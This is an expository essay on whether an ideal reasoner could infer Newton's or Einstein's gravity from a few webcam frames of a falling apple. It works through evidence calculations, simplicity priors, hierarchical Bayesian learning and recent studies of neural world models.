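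The opponent later posted a test file of more than a million bytes. A participant found that it consisted of 7-digit groups, each with one error-detecting digit, and that four groups made up a pixel. The participant also identified the colour filter over the imaginary sensor and the rule for its random noise, and recovered a photograph of a piece of bismuth. The picture was recognisable even when someone grouped the digits wrongly, which the opponent had not expected.

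This result supported the first commenter's claim about decoding the format, but not the claim about what the best compressed version would contain. The participant estimated that the compressed file would take roughly 742,000 bytes, with about 465,000 of them encoding noise. A general-purpose compressor encoded the rest without a model of the bismuth. The participant thought a three-dimensional model might become worthwhile with dozens or hundreds of pictures from different angles, but not with one. An apple on a plain background is much simpler than a bismuth crystal, so it might need fewer pictures. A machine looking for the shortest description could still go through several frames before including solid objects made the description shorter.

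### Compression and encryption

A compressor removes the regularities that a decoder would look for. It stores only the differences between neighbouring pixels when they are alike, and replaces a repeated block with a reference to the first copy. Zenil and colleagues point out that a receiver who doesn't know the scheme cannot distinguish a fully compressed message from coin tosses. Centauri Dreams' *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) makes a similar point about compressed pictures from aliens, and suggests the senders could include an occasional uncompressed picture, which would stand out.

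Real video formats do not compress fully. They leave headers and block boundaries in the stream, and they make little use of the same solid apple being present throughout. Suppose describing a video format and the scene behind it takes a million digits. Once that description saves more than a million digits in encoding the stream, a program containing it will outweigh one that treats the stream as noise, so the ideal reasoner would eventually find it. A physical machine would have more trouble finding it, because a decompressor that is almost right usually outputs garbage, so there is little to indicate that the search is close.

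Encryption removes even that indication. A million zeros encrypted with a good cipher and a 256-bit key look random under every practical test. The ideal reasoner would still recognise them, because a short program containing the cipher and the key prints the whole file. A machine that had to try keys one by one would have about 10^77 to test, which would take more than 10^51 years at a billion billion keys per second. Cryptographers have found no shortcut for the standard ciphers, though nobody has proved that none exists. If the key is random, as long as the message and used only once, even the ideal reasoner cannot recover the message, because every message of that length fits the data equally well.

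Neither obstacle has to arise with a webcam. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out in the forum argument that people who want an AI to learn from pictures give it plain pixel values.

### When is an interpretation unique?

Even a successful decoding can leave several interpretations that fit equally well. In the knee experiment, the strongest candidate was a mirror image of the knee, and the correct version appeared at the second spike. Reflecting a picture hardly changes its complexity, and neither does swapping black and white. The reasoner also can't determine size from a single camera, because a scene twice as large and twice as far away, with everything moving twice as fast, produces the same frames. These ambiguities don't affect its predictions of what the camera will record, but they would matter if the reasoner had to build something or reach for the apple.

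Suppose a video shows an apple on a string beside a lamp. The apple's height and the lamp's brightness vary independently, and every pixel depends on both in some complicated way. If the pixels were simple weighted sums of the two, a reasoner that saw only the frames, in shuffled order, could usually work out that height and brightness are the two things that vary. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that such hidden causes cannot in general be recovered when the mixture is nonlinear.

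A special case shows why. Rescale the height and the brightness so that each follows the standard bell curve, and call the results a and b. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. A rotation of 45 degrees gives two new quantities,

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

u and v are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and determine every frame just as a and b do. So shuffled frames, however many there are, give no reason to prefer height and brightness to u and v, each of which mixes the two. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2019 for neural networks trained to separate the factors behind a set of pictures. They also trained more than 12,000 such networks and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

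A prior that favours short programs could still prefer height and brightness, if the laws that turn them into pixels are simpler to write down than the laws for u and v. The theorem allows this, because it concerns only how well each description fits the data. But the preference would come entirely from the prior, so more frames would not strengthen it.

Putting the frames back in order can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the apple moves slowly, so that a has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one frame later, while the lamp flickers and b has a correlation of only 0.1. Then the correlation between u now and v one frame later is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. If u and v were separate causes, it would be zero. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved in 2016 and 2017 that time structure makes it possible to recover the causes from much more general mixtures, under certain conditions on how the causes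 vary. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues showed in 2023 that interventions can also help. If someone holds the lamp at a fixed brightness, b stops varying, but u and v continue to vary with the apple. The reasoner in Yudkowsky's example gets ordered frames from the webcam but cannot touch the lamp.

### Learning from a child's camera

Two studies from 2024 tested how much a neural network can learn from video recorded by a camera that a child wore on the head at intervals up to the age of about two. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of this video, together with transcripts of what people said to the child. Given the name of an object and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake used about 200 hours of video from a single child, without any words. On average, their best networks performed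 about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Bria Long and colleagues later released BabyView, a larger collection of sharper video from multiple children that began with 493 hours. They reported that networks trained on it still did worse than those trained on curated pictures. In 2025 Xueyi Ke and colleagues examined the network from Vong's study and found internal units that responded to kinds of objects whose names were not in its training vocabulary.

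The networks in these studies could learn a good deal about objects from hours of ordinary video, with no built-in theory of what an object is. However, their designers had already decoded the video into frames with the rows, columns and colours in place, and some networks had an architecture that treats neighbouring pixels as related. Even with that help, they needed millions of times more data than three frames of a falling apple.

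## What three frames of a falling apple can show

Suppose the reasoner has decoded the feed and has three clear pictures of an apple in mid-air. The critic titotal grants this for the sake of argument, and also grants that the first few pictures would be very informative. One picture eliminates every world that could not have produced it. If the apple has turned slightly by the second, the reasoner could also infer that it is a solid object.

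### Detecting the acceleration

The third picture is the first that can show acceleration, because two positions give only a speed. At 30 frames per second, a freely falling apple drops 9.8/30² m, or about 11 mm, further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. To turn this into bits of evidence, suppose two hypotheses predict values that differ by δ, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve of width σ. If one of the hypotheses is true, it gains on the other by an average of

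δ² / (2σ² ln 2) bits.

Suppose also that the reasoner can locate the apple to within 1 mm, which is one pixel if the picture is 640 pixels wide and shows an area 64 cm wide. Comparing the two drops uses the middle position twice, so the combined error is about 2.4 mm. The formula then gives about 14 bits against the hypothesis that the apple moves at a steady speed, which multiplies the odds against it by roughly 20,000. A reasoner that had to estimate the acceleration from the same frames would gain a few bits less.

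Three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. A fourth frame can start to test this, but after a few more there is little left to learn from the fall, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 would add to the first 2,000. Extra pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records nothing more useful than a toy camera would.

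Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* has the same pattern. The third grid gives the physicists information about second derivatives, which describe acceleration, and forces them to modify their best theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky and titotal therefore agree that the returns diminish quickly, but disagree about how much physics the reasoner could have inferred by then.

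### Why is the apple accelerating?

The frames show that the apple accelerates downwards, but not that masses attract each other. titotal lists several other explanations. The camera may be on a spaceship with its engine running, or the ground may exert a constant force on everything above it. Objects may have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground, or they may simply accelerate unless something stops them. The spaceship is particularly hard to rule out because, according to general relativity, no experiment in a small enough room can distinguish steady acceleration from gravity.

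A second apple in the picture would not help much. If each apple has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives an attraction of

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N.

Each apple accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The acceleration in titotal's post is about a tenth of this, apparently because the post does not divide the force by the mass. In empty space, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and the two would collide after about 30 hours. The post gives a tenth of a nanometre and five days.

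These corrections don't change the argument. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 N of force, which is about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect of the air, because two apples side by side alter the flow between them, and that alone could make them drift together. Cavendish's apparatus had to exclude such disturbances.

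The post goes further and argues that two apples falling side by side are evidence against Newton's law, for a reasoner that has never heard of the Earth. But the video is evidence only against versions of the law in which gravity is much stronger than it is. Over a fall of 0.4 m, which takes 0.29 seconds, gravity between the apples would have to be nearly a billion times stronger to move each of them by 1 mm.

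But if the attraction is weak, the apple's fall requires an enormous mass outside the picture. By titotal's estimate, it would be 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything visible, and its centre would be six or seven orders of magnitude further away. In the post, titotal considers this implausible by Ockham's razor. A commenter replied that a reasoner would naturally imagine a world larger than the picture, and that planets are not a strange idea once masses attract.

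The reply is right that a prior based on program length hardly penalises large objects, since a program can specify a mass of 10²⁵ kg in only a few more digits than a mass of 10⁵ kg. But the prior does penalise unnecessary numbers. The video determines only the combination GM/R², which is 9.8 m/s², where M is the unseen mass and R is the distance to its centre. The hypothesis that everything accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s² fits the frames equally well and uses one number instead of the three in Newton's law (G, M and R).

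The force also need not weaken with the square of the distance, and the post mentions the cube and the logarithm as alternatives. Commenters answered that the square is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly from a point covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that this makes the square worth considering, but asked what in the frames shows that the force varies with distance at all. The apple's acceleration does increase as it approaches the Earth, but over a fall of 0.4 m this carries it only about 8 nanometres further than a uniform force would.

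### Comparing Newton with Einstein

The difference between the two theories of gravity is far smaller. Both have to take the local strength of gravity from the video, so they can disagree only about finer details of the motion. For a slow object near the Earth, these are of the order of v²/c², where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 3 m/s, which is about the apple's speed after falling 0.4 m, v²/c² is 10⁻¹⁶. The theories therefore disagree about the apple's position by about

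0.4 m × 10⁻¹⁶ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ m,

or roughly a fortieth of the width of a proton.

Rearranging the formula for the average evidence gives the number of independent measurements needed for one bit, 2 ln 2 × (σ/δ)². The results for an error of 1 mm are below.

| Hypotheses compared | Difference in prediction | Measurements for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity grows stronger nearer the ground, or is uniform (0.4 m fall) | 8 × 10⁻⁹ m | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
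| Two apples attract each other, or do not (ten seconds in empty space) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ m in the gap | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Einstein's theory or Newton's (0.4 m fall) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 10²⁷ |

A webcam running at 30 frames per second since the Big Bang would have recorded about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ frames. Even if each frame counted as a full measurement, it would take tens of millions of such webcams to supply one bit of evidence in favour of Einstein. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero, which would not be true of any real lens or sensor at this scale.

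The two theories therefore have practically equal likelihoods, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives a general rule that leads to the same result. When theories explain only some of the observations, he adds to each theory's length the length of a table of the digits it gets wrong, and prefers the theory with the smaller total. Einstein's table is shorter than Newton's for planetary positions, but the tables are the same for the apple, so only the lengths of the theories matter there.

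Observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the Sun distinguished general relativity from Newton's theory, but a picture of an apple shows neither. By modern figures, Newton's theory leaves 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's drift unexplained, not the 38 in titotal's post.

### Which theory is simpler?

If the choice depends on the prior, it matters which theory is simpler. To titotal, Newton's is obviously simpler. It takes far fewer symbols to write out, is easier to compute with, and does not require curved space and time. Someone programming a simulation of an apple falling in a room would use neither theory and would just make the apple accelerate at a constant rate.

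Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, disagreed in the comments. Einstein's field equations fit on one short line in suitable notation. He argued that they look complicated to us partly because we treat flat space as needing no explanation and curved space as an extra. A superintelligence that had spent the equivalent of many lifetimes on curved geometry might find general relativity at least as natural as Newton's law. He did not claim to know which was simpler, and he declined to defend the claim about three frames.

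Byrnes also objected to judging a theory by how easy it is to simulate. The equations for the force that holds atomic nuclei together are short and elegant, but nobody has a method for solving them numerically in every case. Programmers store positions to a limited number of decimal places without believing that objects really move in tiny jumps. A reasoner that believed in general relativity could still calculate an apple's path with Newton's law, knowing that the law is a good approximation.

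Solomonoff's prior supports each side in part. A hypothesis here is a program that prints the frames, so the code that solves the equations counts towards its length, as titotal's comparison suggests. The program's running time does not count, so Byrnes is right that slow calculations are no objection. A crude solver that works for many kinds of equation might be fairly short, and then the two programs would differ less in length than practical simulations do. But Einstein's equations would still need extra code to describe the geometry and choose coordinates, so Newton's program is probably shorter. Each extra bit in Einstein's program would halve the odds on his theory, but someone would have to make a serious attempt to write both programs to find out how many extra bits it needs.

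Which theory of gravity is simpler may also depend on what else it has to explain. In the same discussion, titotal accepted that general relativity could be called simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electricity, magnetism and light. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with a universal speed limit, and repairing the theory is harder than replacing it. Byrnes added that a reasoner that had already thought of quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, would find general relativity much more natural than Newton's theory. But a reasoner with three frames has none of this knowledge unless the frames provide it.

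### Evidence from light and from the objects themselves

Several people who replied to titotal thought that the way light behaves in the picture would reveal more than the apple's fall. A picture of a real apple has shadows, highlights and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. One commenter proposed that the reasoner could work from these to Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity, magnetism and light, then to special relativity, and then to general relativity.

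Light provides more data than the fall, since a shadow affects thousands of pixels and the apple's path comes down to a few numbers. But the assumption that light travels in straight lines and changes direction at surfaces can explain most of this data. Light takes about 3.3 nanoseconds to cross a metre, and an apple falling at 3 m/s moves 10 nanometres in that time, so the frames don't even show that light has a finite speed. Colour is not much more useful. A webcam records three totals for each pixel, one through each of its filters, and as titotal pointed out, three numbers cannot reveal a full spectrum. Another participant hoped to find the dark lines that chemical elements leave in sunlight, but was told that ordinary cameras are not sensitive enough to detect them.

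In another discussion, someone arguing for the strong claim suggested that any picture of the night sky would contain signs of gravity bending light. Each pixel of a webcam with a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across covers about 112 arcseconds. The Sun bends light from a star at the edge of its disc by 1.75 arcseconds, and light from a star 90 degrees away by only about 0.004 arcseconds.

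Yudkowsky's other example was a single frame of a bent blade of grass. The reasoner could model the blade as a uniform strip, try out different forces, and conclude that something pulls it down. But titotal objects that it would not know the blade's density, its mass or what keeps it upright, which depends on structures inside the plant that no webcam can see. The mechanics of bending supports the objection. The shape of a uniform springy strip that droops under its own weight depends only on

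(weight per metre × length³) / stiffness.

A blade of grass with half the stiffness in half the gravity would look exactly the same, so the picture doesn't reveal the strength of gravity, let alone its cause.

A more ambitious reply appealed to the existence of apples and grass. Living things depend on chemistry, and chemistry depends on quantum physics. A reasoner that could simulate many possible universes would find no apples in those with purely Newtonian matter, and could rule them out. *That Alien Message* describes something close to this as the theoretical limit. The argument gives the reasoner some grounds for believing in quantum physics but not in Einstein's theory of gravity, since an apple needs a planet and a star, and Newtonian gravity can hold both together.

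In the post, titotal anticipates this reply by asking readers to study a picture of an apple and another of some grass. He then reveals that both are computer graphics, and that the code behind them contains neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. A picture of an apple therefore does not require any particular physics, and the reasoner has to allow that its own world may be a simulation with only as much physics as the programmers needed.

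Commenters answered that a program that draws a convincing apple is much longer than the laws of physics, and that whoever wrote it must live in a universe with apples or something like them. This is a reasonable argument about prior probabilities. But titotal's argument against certainty is still valid, since identical pictures can come from a world with general relativity or from a few files on an animator's computer.

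### The cost of the camera and the scene

The comparison so far covers only laws, but a hypothesis also needs a bridge rule and a description of the scene. Hutter is one of the few writers to estimate such lengths in bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of particle physics and gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that (16,000 bits). He calls these numbers a rule of thumb.

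Locating an observer in the universe takes far fewer bits. If about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, picking the Sun from a list of them takes 75 bits. Another 3 bits select the Earth from eight planets, and 33 select one person from seven billion, for a total of 111. Specifying a place in the visible universe to the nearest millimetre and a time since the Big Bang to the nearest millisecond takes only about 370 bits.

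These figures make it seem that a large universe can be described in few bits, but they omit the workings of the camera and the role of chance. If the laws are probabilistic, as quantum physics seems to be, the hypothesis has to specify which of the possible histories led to this apple and this webcam. One commenter guessed that bridge rules and local conditions would take a megabyte, or about eight million bits. For comparison, three uncompressed colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain only 22 million bits, and much of that is noise or repetition.

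If Newton's and Einstein's theories are combined with the same scene and bridge rule, both gain the same description length, so the addition doesn't affect the comparison between them. It does matter when the rival is a cruder hypothesis that needs little of this extra description. Such a hypothesis might consist of a fixed background and a red patch whose height in pixels changes at a steadily increasing rate. It has no planet, lens or sensor, and it needs almost no bridge rule because its laws are already about pixels. A commenter on titotal's post expected AIXI to give most of its probability to hypotheses of this kind, with less elegant laws than Newton's but simpler bridge rules.

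Hutter's own rule supports the objection. He says we should choose the theory for which the laws, the initial conditions and the description of the observer have the smallest total length. His example is the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred model of the planets. An astronomer on Earth who uses the Sun-centred model has to convert its predictions into positions in the sky. If both models fitted perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if its laws saved more bits than the conversion added.

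For the physical hypothesis to outweigh the crude one, the laws of physics would have to shorten the description of the webcam's frames by more bits than it takes to state them. Hutter's lowest figure for stating the laws is 16,000 bits. If using them saved 6,000 bits across the three frames, perhaps by accounting for the shading on the apple, and nothing else differed, the physical hypothesis would still have only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, of the crude one's weight. More video would shift the balance toward the physical hypothesis, because the laws have to be stated only once but can save bits in every new scene. The convergence bound on Solomonoff induction implies that the crude hypothesis will not keep the greater weight if it goes on predicting badly, but three similar frames provide little opportunity for its predictions to fail.

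Some writers regard this as a fault in the prior, which penalizes a bit in the bridge rule as much as a bit in the laws. One proposal is to judge the laws by their length and the bridge rule by how easy it is to compute. Another commenter suggested that the reasoner first find a rough model that describes the frames, then search for simple fundamental theories that could underlie it. Under either scheme, general relativity could get onto a shortlist before it had saved enough bits in compressing the video to offset its own length.

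### Considered, probable or useful

The two-stage method best supports the weakest reading of the webcam claim, in which general relativity is only a hypothesis under consideration. Yudkowsky sketched a similar route in another 2008 post. In that sketch, a mind that saw an apple fall would notice the constant acceleration, generalise to Newton's laws, dislike their action at a distance, and look for a theory with a speed limit in which influences pass from place to place. It would then think that general relativity might be worth testing. Nothing in titotal's calculations rules this out for a reasoner with enough mathematics and computing time. The frames would provide the acceleration, which eliminates a great many other worlds, but the reasoner would have to rely on its taste in theories to get from there to general relativity.

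The claim fails if it means that the frames make general relativity probable. They raise the probabilities of general relativity, Newton's theory and plain constant acceleration by practically the same factor. If general relativity were more probable than the other two after the frames, it would have been more probable before them.

The claim is no more plausible if it means that the reasoner could use general relativity. The reasoner needs only the constant acceleration to predict the fourth frame. General relativity does matter for satellite navigation, because clocks in orbit run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. But calculating the correction for this difference requires the speed of light, the strength of the Earth's gravity at different heights and the satellite's orbit. The reasoner can't get any of these from the apple, and without a known length in the picture it can't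 even convert the apple's acceleration from pixels into metres.

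## Building a model of how the world works

The acceleration of a falling apple describes one object in one scene. A world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, has to cover much more. Given more than three frames of video, a reasoner could build a world model in stages, first identifying objects, then finding rules for how each one moves, and then inferring general laws from those rules.

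### From objects to laws

Once the reasoner can track an object, it can look for a rule that gives the next position from earlier ones. If frames are Δt apart and the object has acceleration a, then to a good approximation

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)².

If a = 0, the object repeats its last step. For the apple, a is constant, and the last term is 11 mm, the amount by which each step exceeds the one before. For a weight on a spring, a points back to the resting position and grows with the distance from it. For a planet, a points towards the star and weakens with the square of the distance.

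The three rules differ only in how the acceleration, a, depends on where things are. A reasoner that knew this would need much less data about a fourth system, because it could ignore everything before the previous frame and look only for the acceleration. But it has to learn this general pattern from particular systems, which it seems it would have to understand first.

### Bags of marbles

Hierarchical Bayesian learning avoids this problem by learning at both levels at once. The lower level has hypotheses about particular systems, and the upper level has hypotheses about what kinds of system to expect. Tenenbaum and Niyogi (2003), in *Learning Causal Laws*, argued that people's causal knowledge needs such an upper level. A list of which things cause which would leave out the laws that let people form sensible hypotheses about something new.

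Suppose a reasoner has many large bags of marbles, and every marble is either black or white. One theory is that each bag contains a single colour, with all-black and all-white bags equally common. The other is that each bag is an even mixture. The reasoner gives each theory a prior of one half and draws two marbles from each bag.

The probability of drawing two black marbles from a bag is 1/2 if each bag has a single colour, because half the bags are black, and 1/4 if bags are mixed. A matching pair of either colour is therefore one bit of evidence for single-colour bags, and matching pairs from ten bags raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. After that, one marble from an eleventh bag is enough to predict the rest almost with certainty.

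In general, the posterior probability of a theory T is

P(T | data) ∝ P(T) × ∏ₛ Σ_R P(data from s | R) × P(R | T).

The sum covers every possible description R of a system s, such as the contents of a bag, and the product covers all the systems. The reasoner never has to settle on one description of any system, so it can learn the upper level first.

The reasoner can learn that bags each hold a single colour before it knows the colour of many of them. Suppose the light is poor and it misreads one marble in five. Two readings from a single-colour bag then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, against 0.5 for a mixed bag. Each match multiplies the odds on single-colour bags by 1.36, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.64. If 68 pairs out of 100 match, the odds reach about 750 to 1. Yet the reasoner has no idea of the colour of the 32 bags with mismatched readings, and is only 94% sure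 of the others.

### Learning what a cause is

In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) tested this effect on a more abstract subject. Their simulated learner observed 50 systems of four variables each. At the lower level, it had to work out which of 543 possible diagrams showed how the variables in each system depended on one another. At the upper level, it had to consider 691 theories of how causes work in general. The correct theory included the idea of an intervention, such as someone flipping a switch, which is a variable that nothing else in the system influences and that directly affects only one other variable.

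In most runs, the correct theory ranked highest after fewer than 30 observations per system, before the learner had found most of the correct diagrams. By about 60 observations per system, it found diagrams as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". They also found that observing more systems helped more than observing each system more times. For the same total number of observations, learning was very slow with five systems and fast with 500, even with only a few observations of each.

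This is encouraging for physics, since every moving object is evidence about what rules of motion are like. A reasoner with three frames of one apple benefits least, because it has only one system to learn from. The simulation also gave the learner two advantages that a reasoner facing the real world lacks. The data came from one of the 691 theories, which guaranteed realizability (the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis space), and the program could check every theory and every diagram in turn.

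### How much knowledge does a learner need to start with?

Goodman and colleagues' learner started with a language for stating theories, which included "for all", "not" and "or", and with a visible feature that marked the interventions. Learning was extremely slow without any such feature, but features that together identified only half of the interventions were enough to make it fast. A baby's sense of having done something itself might be such a feature. Goodman and colleagues call their position "minimal nativism", the view that a powerful general learning mechanism needs only a few crude, specialised hints from perception.

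Every learner needs some inductive bias. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. Even Solomonoff's reasoner favors some programs over others, depending on which universal machine it uses. So learning "from scratch" can only mean starting with biases that are not specific to the subject. Whether such general biases are enough in practice is an open question.

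The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that humans start with more. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) summarises her theory of core knowledge, which holds that people have innate or early-developing systems for objects, space, number and agents. The object system leads people to expect things to move as connected wholes along continuous paths and not to pass through each other. Much of the evidence comes from infants, who look longer at events that break these rules. Goodman's simulation weakens the inference from "early" to "innate", because abstract knowledge can be learned so quickly that it looks inborn. But researchers have also found such expectations in chicks, which they can test soon after hatching, before the chicks have had much time to learn.

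Video games can be used to compare machines that start with different amounts of knowledge. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a deep reinforcement learning program that used a neural network to learn by trial and error which actions raised its score. It started with almost no knowledge of objects and was "model-free", meaning it learned the value of actions without learning to predict what the game would do next. It trained on each game for about 924 hours of play, while the professional player it was compared with had about two hours. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) attributes much of people's flexibility to planning with a model. A good player of Frostbite, a game about jumping between ice floes, could switch to a new goal with little or no further practice, because their model of the game would still apply.

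Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a system that learns such models, described in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). The system represents a game as a short program that specifies the kinds of object and what happens when they collide. It uses Bayesian inference to choose between these programs and plans by running the likely ones. On 90 games in the style of early Atari titles, it learned about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play. That is a tiny fraction of DQN's 924 hours, but the comparison is rough because the games were different.

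Much of this advantage came from the designers. They gave the program objects instead of pixels, and had it express its hypotheses in a language suited to describing such games. Its success is good evidence that a learner with the right hypothesis space can build a useful model from very little data, but it doesn't show how a machine without that help would find one.

### Extracting physics from video

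Other researchers have tried to derive physical laws from video with less help. In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark recovered equations of motion from artificial videos that they had distorted as if filmed through a warped lens.

1. A neural network compresses each frame into a few numbers. Its training rewards numbers that change in a simple and predictable way from frame to frame.
2. A search program looks for short formulas that describe how those numbers change.

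The first step often undid the distortion and recovered ordinary straight-line coordinates, because they make the laws of motion simpler. This is a practical version of preferring the height of an apple and the brightness of a lamp to arbitrary mixtures of the two. The researchers supplied the preference for simple laws and chose videos in which simple laws held.

In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues tried to count how many variables are needed to describe the system shown in a video. They trained a network to predict the next frames through a narrow internal layer, then measured the dimension of the set of states that layer took. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, has four state variables (two angles and two speeds of rotation), and the method estimated about 4.7. It also estimated 24 variables for the flames in a fireplace, which nobody can describe so neatly. Two of the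 four variables the network used for the double pendulum roughly matched the angles, but the researchers could not identify the others. A machine may therefore find variables that are sufficient for prediction but that no physicist would recognise, and knowing the number of variables does not reveal the law that connects them.

Garrido and colleagues asked a less demanding question about ordinary video. They studied V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts an internal description of each hidden part rather than the image itself. Because it also learns how to form these descriptions, it can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact texture of grass. They then showed it pairs of videos, one of which contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They counted the network as correct if its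 prediction error was larger for the impossible video.

V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on one set of test videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third, where guessing would score 50%. A network that predicted pixels and two video-capable language models of the time did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video, perhaps two weeks of a baby's waking life, still beat chance on the first set. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't have to be built in.

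The result supports this for the persistence of objects, but less so for other physics. A smaller version of V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid things pass through each other. It had some success with gravity in the second set of videos (75%, against 55% for untrained networks), but no statistically significant success in the third. The researchers mainly blame the low frame rate.

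Later results were less favourable. In 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues released a harder test with more complex scenes, on which most models scored close to chance while people were almost perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that watching may not be enough.

It is also easier to notice an impossible event than to predict a possible one far ahead. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) used images of a simulated pendulum to train a network based on V-JEPA's successor, then gave it two images and had it predict the next 20 seconds of motion. Its typical error was about 50 degrees, and it often lost track of the swing. When they used the network only to estimate the starting state and calculated the motion from a learned energy function, the error fell to about 13 degrees. Both versions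 had the true positions and speeds as training labels, and the researchers supplied the general form of the mechanical equations, so the network had to learn only the details.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of force

A long-range forecast can be accurate without being based on the right law. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Newton explained the ellipses by a force, gravity, that also accounts for the tides and for falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits acquires Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's.

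They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters. The training data were 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of up to 1,000 positions of a star and its planets. The network had to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had not moved.

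The researchers then tested what the network had learned by giving it new tasks with few examples. A network that represents orbits in Newton's terms should quickly learn to predict any quantity that depends simply on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets of such quantities and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

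The most direct test was whether the network could predict the force between a planet and its star, which in Newton's law depends only on their masses and the distance between them. The researchers gave the network the correct force at 1% of the positions in our solar system and asked it to predict the rest. The forces it predicted often pointed in the wrong direction. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which includes one of the two masses, m₁, but not the distance.

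A light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so no reasoner could work out the strength of the force in this test from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct force values from every test system, after which only the distance still varied. They also checked the formula search by replacing the network with a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples, which shows that it works, but the simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, whereas the network had to infer the masses and velocities.

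Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always suggested legal ones. When the researchers asked them for the whole board, they often gave a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned as much about the board as their training required.

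They also gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of positions, ten of them with correct force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most predictions for the remaining positions were poor, even though the models' training data certainly included Newton's law. But the experiment was small, with five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

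### Kepler's model or Newton's?

Ziming Liu, a physicist who works on neural networks, replied that predicting motion does not require Newton's laws. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, he points out that people catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and argues that several world models can fit the same observations equally well. In his view, the transformer had learned Kepler's laws.

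The training data support part of this reply. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other because it is so small. Every simulated planet therefore followed a perfect ellipse, and Kepler's laws and Newton's gave the data the same likelihood. As in the example of Newton, Einstein and the apple, more data of the same kind could not have separated them, so the choice between them depended on the network's inductive bias.

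The format of the data may also have made Newton's law of gravity harder to learn. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so a bin was about 0.014 AU wide. In half of the sequences, the positions were a week apart. From one week to the next, the Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly movement by about 0.0145 AU, or one bin, and Jupiter's weekly movement by about a twenty-seventh of a bin. Anyone trying to calculate the force from three neighbouring positions would mostly be measuring rounding error. Fitting a curve to many positions works much better.

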